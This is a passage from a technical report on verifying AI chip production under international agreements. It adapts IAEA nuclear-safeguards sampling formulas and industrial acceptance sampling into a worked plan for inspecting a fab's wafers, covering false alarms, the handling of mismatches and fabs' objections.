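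The fraud also continued for a time after it was exposed. Hitachi Chemical announced the battery case on 29 June 2018. On 17 July, when a customer asked for its batteries to be tested again, three of them failed, and the quality assurance department sent a certificate stating that they had passed.

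## Sampling built to find deliberate concealment

Hitachi Chemical's customers relied on sampling schemes that assumed the supplier was honest. The closest working example of sampling against a deliberate opponent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use their civil nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It plans its sampling as if a plant's operator might be lying.

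Operators declare how much uranium or plutonium is in each item they hold, such as a fuel assembly, a drum or a cylinder of gas. Inspectors draw a sample of items and measure whether the contents match the declaration. In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) accepts that a wrong entry may be an innocent mistake but, for planning purposes, treats every one as an attempt to hide missing material.

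### How missing material becomes a falsified item

In the manual's example, a plant starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should have 700 left. If somebody removes 100, only 600 remain. If the operator records 600, the accounts will be 100 units short. If the operator records 700, the accounts will balance, but some items will contain less than the records state. The IAEA checks the accounts to find the first kind of loss and measures items to find the second.

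The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists ways to hide the removal of nuclear material, such as replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, tampering with the agency's seals and cameras, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

### From a share to a number

Industrial plans are used to judge what share of a lot is bad, while the IAEA considers how likely an inspector would be to find at least one falsified item if an operator had falsified enough to matter.

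The goal quantity, M, is the amount of material whose loss the inspection has to detect. It is usually one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

A cheat who wants to touch as few items as possible will empty each one completely. If each item holds an amount x, the cheat needs M/x items to obtain a goal quantity M, rounded up to a whole number D. For example, if each cylinder holds 60 kg of uranium-235 and the goal quantity is 75 kg, D is 2.

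The same step works for wafers. If an agreement set the goal quantity at 1,200 undeclared chips and each wafer held 60, D would be 20, as in the running example.

The inspector also chooses b, the accepted chance of missing all D items. The worst-case limit on average outgoing quality instead restricts how many bad items get through on average.

### The sample-size formula

To get from D and b to a sample size, start from the calculation used earlier for the 45-wafer sample. If the inspector tests n of N items, the chance that all D falsified ones escape is

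$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{N-n}{N}\times\frac{N-n-1}{N-1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N-n-D+1}{N-D+1}$$

Each fraction after the first is slightly smaller than the first, so replacing them all with the first gives an upper limit:

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{D}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to b and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

$$n = N\left(1-b^{1/D}\right)$$

With N = 1,000, D = 20 and b = 5%, b^(1/D) is 0.8609 and n is 139.1, which the IAEA rounds up to 140 wafers. By exact calculation, 138 wafers would be enough, with a 4.97% chance of a miss, and 139 would lower that chance to 4.86%.

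The approximation is good when D is small compared with N, and it always errs towards testing too much. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the agency's figure exceeds the exact one by at most three items in all the cases that matter for safeguards. Three extra items can still be a lot in a small population. If 20 wafers in a lot of 25 were undeclared, the formula would call for four tests where two would do. For such cases the 1982 manual has a closer version:

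$$n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-b^{1/D}\right)(2N-D+1)$$

This gives 137.8 for the running example, which rounds up to the exact answer.

The formula also assumes a random draw in which every combination of items is equally likely. The IAEA's glossary requires only that each item have an equal chance of selection. It also lists taking every fifth item as one type of sampling, and a cheat could predict which items would be chosen.

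### Spreading the removal around

Inspectors sort similar items into groups, called strata, and plan each group's sample as if the whole goal quantity came from that group, with a chance b of missing it. A cheat might instead take a little from several groups, which lowers the chance of detection in each. But if the cheat takes a fraction of the goal quantity from one group, the chance of a miss there is b raised to that fraction. The fractions add up to one, so multiplying these chances gives an overall chance of a miss of b.

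The IAEA's manual tests this on a fuel plant with seven groups of items and a b of 5%. Three ways of spreading the removal of 1,500 kg of uranium give an overall chance of a miss between 4.3% and 4.9%. The manual also compares the sample sizes with a game-theory solution, in which the cheat chooses what to falsify and the inspector chooses the samples that work best against that choice. The largest sample is 479 items under game theory and 475 under the formula.

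A fab with four product lines of 250 wafers each could therefore expect an inspector to test 35 wafers from each line, 140 in all. The fab would gain nothing by dividing its 20 undeclared wafers among the lines.

The result is less reliable when the goal quantity amounts to only a few items, because a cheat can't falsify a fraction of an item. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) worked through an invented but realistic enrichment plant. The cheat's best choice was to take 59.8 kg of uranium-235 from one 60 kg cylinder and the rest of the goal quantity from depleted uranium, which gave an 11.2% chance of detection. By the same formulas, the chance would have been about 15.5% if the cheat had used only one type of cylinder.

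### When the test can miss

The formula assumes that a test always recognises a falsified item. Suppose instead that it does so with probability q. Each falsified item is then caught only if the inspector draws it and the test works, which has a chance of qn/N, so the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{N}{q}\left(1-b^{1/D}\right)$$

If the test recognises 90% of undeclared wafers, the inspector needs to test 155 wafers instead of 140. If it recognises 50%, the inspector needs to test 279. If it recognises less than about 14%, even testing all 1,000 wafers once would leave more than a 5% chance of finding no undeclared wafers.

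The exact version, which Bevill and colleagues use, adds up the chances of drawing i falsified items, each multiplied by the chance that the test misses all i:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{i=0}^{D} P(i)\,(1-q)^{i}$$

It has the same form as the earlier formula for a fab that swaps undeclared wafers out of the sample.

These formulas assume that the test fails independently on each item, which is reasonable if failures come from smudged images or noisy readings. But if a fab designed its undeclared chip to resemble the declared one, the test would probably detect all 20 wafers or none of them. No sample size could then raise the chance of detection above q. The same limit applies when a single trick keeps every undeclared wafer out of the sample.

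Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, treat both cases and describe shared errors as the more conservative assumption. If errors are shared, a larger sample can make up for a weak test only if the test's chance of recognition exceeds the detection probability the inspector wants.

### Crude tests on many items, precise tests on few

A cheat who knows that inspectors will notice an empty container may instead take a little from many. This falsifies more items, so the inspector is more likely to draw one, but each is harder to recognise. The IAEA therefore uses two or three kinds of test on samples of different sizes.

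In 1982, the crude test could be as simple as tipping a container to check that it weighed about the right amount. Suppose the crude test detects any item with more than a fifth of its contents missing. A cheat who stays below that limit has to falsify five times as many items as one who empties them, so the inspector can use a much smaller sample for the precise test. In the fuel plant, a group of 12,000 containers needed 470 crude tests but only 96 precise ones.

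*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to used reactor fuel, which plants store under water. The pond in the paper held 2,500 assemblies with 96 fuel pins each, and 384 pins contained a significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors had three instruments. With a viewer that shows the glow of used fuel, an experienced inspector can check an assembly in about three seconds, but can only detect one with no pins left. A digital camera takes a minute or two per assembly and can detect when 30% of the pins are missing. A gamma-ray scanner takes seven minutes, including moving the assembly into place, and can detect one missing pin.

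The table shows the cheat's best options and the number of assemblies the inspector must test to have a 90% chance of detection.

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Instruments that would notice | Assemblies to test with those instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 | 4 | Viewer, camera or scanner | 1,094 |
| 95 | 5 | Camera or scanner | 922 |
| 28 | 14 | Scanner only | 379 |

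One plan covers all three options and assigns 379 assemblies to the scanner, 543 to the camera and 172 to the viewer. It takes about 53 hours of measurement, compared with about 128 hours to scan all 1,094. Krieger and colleagues still considered 53 hours unrealistic. A plan with a 50% chance of detection takes 17 hours.

Cutting the number of precise tests too far makes theft likely to go undetected. In a smaller pond of 2,000 assemblies with more plutonium in each, 20 scans plus the viewer on every other assembly would have only about a 3% chance of detection. A cheat could leave a single pin in each assembly it robbed, and the viewer would not reveal the theft.

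They also suggested that starting with the less precise instrument might lower the chance of detection. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, found an error in that calculation and proved that the order of the instruments makes no difference. They added that real instruments have no sharp threshold and that recognising a falsified assembly can depend on the inspector's judgement.

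An inspector in a fab could pair tests in the same way. If each undeclared wafer carried only undeclared chips, a quick look at one spot on each of 140 wafers might be enough. If the fab could put undeclared chips on just a tenth of each wafer, it would need 200 wafers, and a quick look would usually miss the chips. Checking the whole surface of 15 randomly chosen wafers would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200.

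The spent-fuel calculation does not account for dummy pins that give off a signal like that of real fuel. This is its most important weakness for chips, because a working undeclared chip already passes the fab's ordinary tests.

### The plans side by side

The table applies the plans from earlier sections and the safeguards plan to a lot of 1,000 wafers, 20 of them undeclared. The figures are exact, and "pass" means the inspector accepts the lot under that plan's rule.

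| Plan | Wafers tested | Failures allowed | Chance that the 20 pass, perfect test | Chance that the 20 pass, test recognises 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/2 (AQL 1.0%, normal inspection) | 80 | 2 | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| 80/1 (AQL 0.65%, normal inspection) | 80 | 1 | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| 45/0 (LTPD 5%) | 45 | 0 | 39.5% | 43.4% |
| 116/0 (LTPD 2%) | 116 | 0 | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| 139/0 (safeguards formula, b = 5%) | 139 | 0 | 4.9% | 6.7% |

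The industrial plan 116/0 does almost as well as the safeguards plan, partly because 20 wafers in 1,000 happen to be 2%, the share that 116/0 targets. If the fab made 10,000 wafers and hid the same 20, 116/0 would miss them 79% of the time. The safeguards formula would raise the sample to 1,392, because for a given D and b it tests the same fraction of wafers, here 13.9%, whatever the fab's output. This makes inspecting a large fab expensive, but a cheat can't hide the 20 wafers more easily by making more declared ones.

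Some nuclear sampling still starts from the proportion of defective items. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* provides tables for the US Department of Energy's physical inventories, where the sample has to detect a minimum defect rate.

### Choosing D and b

If a single undeclared wafer mattered, the inspector would have to test 950 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If only five or more mattered, the sample would be 451, and if only 50 or more mattered, 59. The IAEA's goal quantities are based on physics, since a bomb needs a certain amount of material. Chips have no obvious equivalent, so the parties to an agreement would have to negotiate D, the number of undeclared wafers that matters, or the number of chips used to calculate it.

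D also depends on how much each item holds. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* that the agency's method assumes every item in a group holds the same amount. If the fab could get 80 undeclared chips from a wafer instead of 60, it would need only 15 wafers for its 1,200 chips. An inspector who still tested 139 wafers would miss all 15 10.4% of the time, about twice the intended rate.

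The choice of b depends partly on the cost of inspection. The IAEA's common detection levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which would take 12, 35 and 109 wafers in the running example. Even the 20% level can be useful to the agency, because its aims include deterring diversion through the risk of early detection and it returns to the same plants. If the falsified items stayed in storage and the inspectors drew a new sample each time, five inspections at that level would have a 33% chance of finding none of them. Inspectors would not get a second chance to sample wafers that the fab had already shipped.

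### Counting everything first

The formula takes N from the declaration, so the inspector has to know that the declared items are all there and that nothing is missing from the list. The procedures in the IAEA's manual include counting all or a sample of the items and comparing the count with the plant's records. The manual also states, "Material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded."

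The same is true of wafers that a fab leaves out of its declaration. The nuclear accounts offer some protection against such omissions because material that entered a plant must either be there or have left. But according to the manual, they would not reveal material removed before the operator offered its opening inventory for inspection.

### When an honest operator sets off an alarm

With a zero-failure plan, a single mistaken reading is enough to cast suspicion on an honest operator. Under the IAEA's procedure, as Bevill and colleagues describe it, an item counts as falsified if the inspector's measurement is more than three standard deviations below the declared value. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a correctly declared item fails this test about once in 740 measurements. Over 139 such items, the chance of at least one false alarm is 17%.

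The inspector could set a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1% over 139 items, the chance of a false alarm on each item could be only about one in 14,000. But a stricter threshold makes falsified items harder to recognise, which lowers q and requires a larger sample.

The alternative is to investigate each alarm. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, the IAEA looks into the cause whenever a difference exceeds the threshold. Its glossary also provides for a follow-up sample after a defect turns up. The 1982 manual describes three further responses: checking every item in the group, letting the operator improve its records before another inspection soon afterwards, and estimating the effect on the plant's accounts, which it describes as the most likely. Letting a fab improve its records first would be risky, since a cheat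 could use the time to move the remaining wafers.

Repeating the measurement on the same item removes many false alarms because random errors tend to average out. It doesn't help if the instrument is consistently wrong, so the inspector would also need a different instrument or laboratory.

If the first sample contains an undeclared wafer, a clean second sample of 139 wafers should not cancel that finding. Allowing it to would give the fab another try, as with resubmitted lots, and raise its chance of getting all 20 undeclared wafers through from 4.9% to 9.5%.

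## What an inspector could take over from industrial practice

The safeguards formula gives an inspector the number of wafers to test. It doesn't cover how to pick them inside a working fab, what to check on each one, or what to do when a check fails. Quality engineers have worked on these questions for about a century, and much of their practice still works against a cheat if the inspector does the jobs that the producer does in commercial sampling.

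### Which parts survive a cheat

| Part of industrial practice | Verdict | What has to change, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a plan's OC curve in advance | Keep | The curve should run over the number of undeclared wafers, not the share of bad ones. |
| Zero-failure plans and small-lot tables | Keep | The inspector samples a fixed fraction of every lot, so a fab can't dilute its undeclared wafers by making more declared ones. |
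| AQLs and acceptance numbers above zero | Drop | They excuse a few stray defects, and a cheat could use the same allowance. |
| Random choice of lots and items | Keep | The inspector controls the random numbers and draws only after the fab has closed the lot. |
| Samples that the producer draws | Drop | The fab knows which wafers to avoid. |
| Lighter inspection as a reward for a clean record | Drop | A cheat can earn the reward first and cheat afterwards. |
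| Tightening and stopping after failures | Keep, but stricter | One confirmed undeclared wafer stops shipments, and a run of clean lots does not restart them. |
| Resubmitting a rejected lot | Drop | Every new sample gives the cheat another chance. |
| Removing bad items and accepting the rest | Change | The inspector impounds the wafer and checks every other wafer within reach. |
| Worst-case limits on outgoing quality | Keep as a backstop | They cap the average number of undeclared wafers that leave, if the check leaves wafers usable. |
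| Wafer acceptance data and lot histories | Keep as records to test | The fab has to fix them before the draw, and the inspector compares them with the sampled wafers. |

Wafer acceptance data and lot histories take the most work to reuse, because the fab writes them. Cryptographic commitments, which Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would help. The fab would run each wafer's record through a one-way function, which turns any file into a short string, and give the inspector only the strings. If the inspector then picks wafer 17, the fab shares that wafer's record, and the inspector checks that it produces the same string. The fab can't rewrite the record after learning which wafers the inspector wants, and the other records stay private. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea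 to checking AI computations, with random sampling from records the operator has already committed to.

A commitment only shows that nobody has changed a record since the fab wrote it. *Silicon Provenance*, an article from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, recommends digital signatures that bind together a chip's design files, manufacturing data and finished silicon. Signatures have the same limit, since a fab can sign a false entry.

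The inspector therefore has to test the records against the wafers. One way is to remeasure some of the electrical test structures on a sampled wafer. The new readings should agree with the committed ones, because they come from the same structures. A fab that had copied the numbers from another wafer, as Hitachi Chemical's staff did between lots of laminate, would probably fail this test. But a fab that had measured its undeclared wafers would pass, so the readings are evidence about the record-keeping and not about the product.

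The lot history is better evidence about the product, provided it lists the mask used in each lithography step. The history of an undeclared wafer must either list masks that the fab did not declare or be false. The inspector could compare the history with the lithography tools' logs and the masks in storage.

### What proposals for AI agreements specify

Researchers who have proposed international agreements on AI have written little about sampling in fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only three include inspections of chip fabs.

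In one of the three, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors check that a fab has the capacity it claims and is not making or distributing chips without authorisation. Their methods include human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits. They don't specify how many wafers to test or how to choose them. They do propose sampling for data centres, where inspectors would check that a random sample of the declared chips was present. In another of the three, Harack and colleagues consider checks on the chip supply chain important for many agreements but refer readers to other publications for the details.

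A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an article on chip production. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of memory and logic chips through testing, packaging and assembly, and production would stop at any facility where tracking was not feasible. The drafters leave the monitoring methods to a future annex and specify no sampling. They argue that inspectors could easily recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. The memory would not help an inspector looking at logic wafers, because manufacturers add it to the processor later, during packaging.

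Other recent proposals focus on data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They recommend a new inspectorate that would make routine visits to the most important facilities and extra visits after anomalies or requests from states. They do not discuss taking samples in a fab.

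Two older papers come closer to a sampling plan, though for finished chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, in some cases soon after production, and the operator has to present them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips inspectors must sample to catch a forbidden training run. As in the safeguards formula, the share they must sample falls as the violation gets larger.

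In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) deal directly with fabrication, though their main concern is whether anyone has tampered with a chip. They conclude that no single technique protects a chip well enough and recommend layers of checks, with the strongest assurance for the most critical chips.

### A plan for the thousand wafers

The industrial practices that still work against a deliberate cheat can be combined into a plan for the running example of 1,000 declared wafers in 40 lots of 25. Suppose the parties have agreed that 20 undeclared wafers matter and that inspectors should have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

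1. The fab declares every product it makes, with its set of masks. The list includes trial versions and test wafers. For each product, the fab hands over a reference wafer, and a neutral laboratory takes apart one of its chips.
2. When a lot is finished, the fab registers its 25 wafers and the commitments to their records. The inspectors, who are stationed at the fab, seal the carrier.
3. The inspectors draw four wafers from the lot at random, so that all 12,650 possible sets of four are equally likely.
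4. The inspectors check the four wafers. If all of them match the declaration, the lot can leave.

The random numbers must be generated after the fab registers the lot. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on catching chips that a manufacturer has secretly altered, suggests using a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers. The fab could then confirm that the inspectors were not steering the draw towards a customer's secret product, and the inspectors would know that the fab could not have predicted it. The fab learns the result at the same moment as the inspectors, so the carrier must be sealed by then. ISO's procedures for choosing lots at random could use the same source, but in this plan the inspectors visit every lot and need random numbers only to choose wafers.

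The wafers get different checks.

| Check | Wafers | What the inspector compares |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the dies, and an image of one randomly chosen die | All 160 | The reference wafer |
| Image of the whole surface, electrical readings and lot history | 40, one from each lot | The reference wafer and the committed records |
| Removal of one die, layer by layer, in a laboratory | 40, with a die from each of the other 120 under seal | The declared design |

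The image of the whole surface is meant to catch a fab that puts declared and undeclared chips on the same wafer. If half the chips on each wafer were undeclared, the fab would need 40 wafers instead of 20 to get the same number of undeclared chips. Its chance of getting them all past the two image checks would fall from 3.1% to 1.5%.

The laboratory work guards against an undeclared chip whose visible layers imitate the declared one. If the imitation passed every other check, the 40 dies would still expose it 55.8% of the time. Opening the 120 sealed dies would raise the chance of detection to 96.9%. The fab would know that the inspectors might open them at any time.

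The next table shows why four wafers per lot is a reasonable number. The figures are for a fab that has spread its undeclared wafers over as many lots as possible, which gives it the best chance of escaping detection by this draw.

| Wafers drawn from each lot | Wafers drawn in all | Chance of catching 20 undeclared wafers | The same, if the check recognises 90% | Chance of catching 5 undeclared wafers |
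|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55.8% | 52.0% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 80 | 81.1% | 77.6% | 34.1% |
| 3 | 120 | 92.2% | 89.8% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 160 | 96.9% | 95.5% | 58.2% |
| 5 | 200 | 98.8% | 98.1% | 67.2% |

Sampling four wafers per lot meets the 95% target even if the check misses one undeclared wafer in ten. It takes 20 more wafers than a single draw of 140 from the whole thousand, but the inspectors can clear each lot as it is finished instead of holding all the lots until the last one is done.

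The parties can publish what a clean result would mean before the first inspection. With a perfect check, if 14 or more of the thousand wafers were undeclared, inspectors would catch the fab at least 91% of the time. A fab that needs only five undeclared wafers would still escape 41.8% of the time. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that random inspection is useful when a cheat has to alter many chips, but cannot protect a system that one altered chip would compromise.

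The plan also limits how many undeclared wafers leave on average. Suppose the fab puts one undeclared wafer in every lot and the inspectors stop all shipments at the first find. Each lot gets through 84% of the time, so an average of 5.25 undeclared wafers leave before the first find. Putting more in each lot lowers the average, so 5.25 is a worst-case outgoing limit like Girshick's.

The 90% figure for the image check needs its own evidence, which the industry's qualification plans can help provide. The workshop notes suggest mixing some deliberately altered chips into the batch to catch careless examiners. Inspectors could do the same with wafers of a different product. If the people running the check recognised all 22 planted wafers, the industry's 22/0 plan would give 90% confidence that they miss no more than one in ten. This test would measure ordinary mistakes, but not how often the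 check would miss a chip designed to deceive it.

None of this covers wafers that the fab never registers, so the inspectors also have to count wafers. Every blank wafer that enters the fab must be in process, in a registered lot or in the scrap. TSMC had a large number of wafers to write off after its photoresist accident, and a fab in that position could divert 20 good wafers by listing them as scrap. The draft treaty counts broken AI chips as working until the inspecting body certifies their destruction, and applying the same rule to scrapped wafers would close this gap.

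Inspectors also have to watch the factory's exits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Wafers are much easier to hide than missiles, and inspectors at the gate would check only how many wafers left, not what was on them.

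### After a mismatch

If the image of a wafer from lot 23 does not match the reference, the inspectors seal the wafer and hold every lot still at the fab before deciding whether the alarm is real.

They then repeat the check on the same wafer with a different instrument. If the first check wrongly flags one declared wafer in a thousand, an honest fab has a 14.8% chance of at least one flag in 160 checks. If the second instrument wrongly confirms one false flag in a hundred, and its errors are independent of the first instrument's, the chance of a confirmed false alarm drops to about 0.16%. A fab that makes a million wafers a year would still face one or two confirmed false alarms each year. A laboratory should therefore examine the chip before anyone accuses the fab.

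The workshop notes leave open how anyone could check a laboratory's claim about a chip that the analysis has destroyed. This is easier with a wafer, which usually carries dozens of copies of the same chip. The inspectors could send copies to their own laboratory, to one that the fab's government chooses and to a neutral one, and keep the rest under seal. They could also hide each suspect chip among four from the reference wafer. A laboratory that saw no difference would pick the suspect chip by luck one time in five, and three such laboratories would all pick it one time in 125. If the laboratories still disagreed, they could repeat the work in front of observers from both sides.

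An alarm is false if the laboratories find that the suspect chip matches the declared design. The inspectors then release the lots and record the error against the instrument. They can clear an alarm only with evidence about the wafer the suspect chip came from, so a clean second sample is not enough.

A real mismatch can also have an innocent cause. For example, a robot might put a wafer in the wrong carrier. The wafer would then be missing from the lot where it belongs, and the inspectors can look for that gap in the records that the fab committed to before the draw. They should give no weight to an explanation that depends on records from after the draw. If the wafer instead carries a trial version that the fab forgot to declare, that is a breach, though probably a minor one.

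Meanwhile, the inspectors check every wafer in the lots they are holding and open the sealed dies from the lots that have left. The draw covers 16% of wafers, so each undeclared wafer in the sample suggests about six in the whole output. The follow-up shows whether lot 23 was an isolated case and, if not, how large the programme is.

If the fab cannot hand over a selected wafer, or the wafer breaks on the way to the instrument, the inspectors should check its whole lot. Honest fabs do break wafers, so this rule will cause some unnecessary work. Without it, a fab could avoid detection by withholding or breaking any undeclared wafer that the inspectors selected.

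If the mismatch is still unexplained at a fixed deadline, the case should go to all the parties automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to demand formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They want automatic triggers, so that verification does not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another. Automatic referral would also leave less room to argue about whether a technical mismatch means anything. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* raises this problem of plausible deniability.

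Shipments should resume only after the inspectors have found out how the wafer got there and closed that route. The military sampling standard has a similar rule for a producer who keeps failing tightened inspection, and the draft treaty has one for production that nobody can track. The commercial rule that ends tightened inspection after five clean lots should not apply, because a cheat would know how many clean lots to submit before cheating again.

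### Whether inspection could ever become lighter

A fab with years of clean results will ask for fewer checks, and commercial practice supports this. ISO describes reduced and skip-lot inspection as an incentive for consistently good quality. An agreement could safely offer that incentive only if the lightest inspection a fab can reach is good enough by itself, because a cheat will wait until it reaches that level before breaking the rules.

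Girshick noted that each of his plans for continuous production requires a minimum amount of inspection, however good recent quality has been. A treaty could also set a minimum, and it should apply to the wafers in each lot. Testing one wafer from every lot would have at least a 55.8% chance of finding one or more of the 20 undeclared wafers. The skip-lot scheme tests about as many wafers, but its chance could be as low as 20%.

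Whether a 55.8% chance of detection is enough depends on the penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows from cryptography the model of an adversary who will cheat only if it can stay hidden. Such an adversary will not cheat when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With four wafers per lot, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain. With one wafer per lot it has to be 1.8 times the gain, and with the skip-lot scheme five times. A fab that hid 20 wafers in every thousand would get three batches in a row past the one-wafer minimum 8.6% of the time. The minimum is therefore a fair defence against a lasting programme, but a state that needed one batch and expected a mild penalty might well take the risk.

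The type of chip a production line can make is a better reason for lighter inspection than the line's record. Ilhan and colleagues likewise advise matching assurance to how critical the chips are. An older line makes weaker chips, so a cheat would need more of them. If the smallest diversion that mattered on such a line were 80 undeclared wafers per thousand instead of 20, testing one wafer from each lot would detect it 96.4% of the time. The fab could not qualify for lighter inspection through a period of good behavior, and it would lose it by installing better equipment.

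The tiers would need regular review. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on fabs to weaken as developers need less computing power to reach a dangerous capability, because simpler fabs could then make enough chips.

### What a fab would object to

The most obvious objection is the workload. At four wafers in 25, inspectors would have had to check about 1.6 million of the 10.1 million wafers that TSMC shipped in 2019. An agreement on AI chips would cover only part of that output. According to the draft treaty, most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two per site. The plan for fabs would cover far fewer sites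 but need permanent staff at each.

Finding staff could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fab engineers are in a different job market, but an inspectorate would still have to compete with chipmakers to hire them.

A fab would also worry about losing wafers. Taking images and electrical readings leaves a wafer usable, as long as the inspectors' instruments are inside the cleanroom. If sampled wafers had to leave the cleanroom for good, the fab would lose 16% of its output, which no fab would accept. For the laboratory work, the inspectors need one die from each sampled wafer, or 160 dies per thousand wafers. They would have to collect these when the wafer is sawn, often at another company's plant, so the agreement would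 also have to cover packaging.

Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. Leading foundries and chip designers depend on trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" against any inspection of production that might reveal them. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied for the same reason against a verification protocol for the treaty that bans biological weapons, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The draft in *Article X*, from If Anyone Builds It, obliges the inspecting body to protect commercial and industrial secrets, but an engineer who saw a rival's process during an inspection would still remember it.

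The plan can reduce this problem, because the inspectors need to know only whether a sampled wafer matches the reference, not how the chip works. An instrument could hold the reference image internally and report only a match or a mismatch. The missile treaty relied on a similar system that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving the Soviet factory were permitted ones. Harack and colleagues point out that development of that system began years before the treaty was signed. Both sides would have to build and examine the instrument for the fab together, since either could benefit from a hidden flaw in it.

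The instrument would only prove that the wafers match the reference chip, so someone would still have to check that this chip is what the fab declared. No known method can image all the layers of an advanced chip without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues, although the workshop notes mention X-ray and infrared techniques that look promising. For now, a neutral laboratory would have to take apart at least one chip of every product and see its design. A fab with as many products as STMicroelectronics' in Crolles would need more than 200 teardowns before inspections could begin, and another for every new set of masks.
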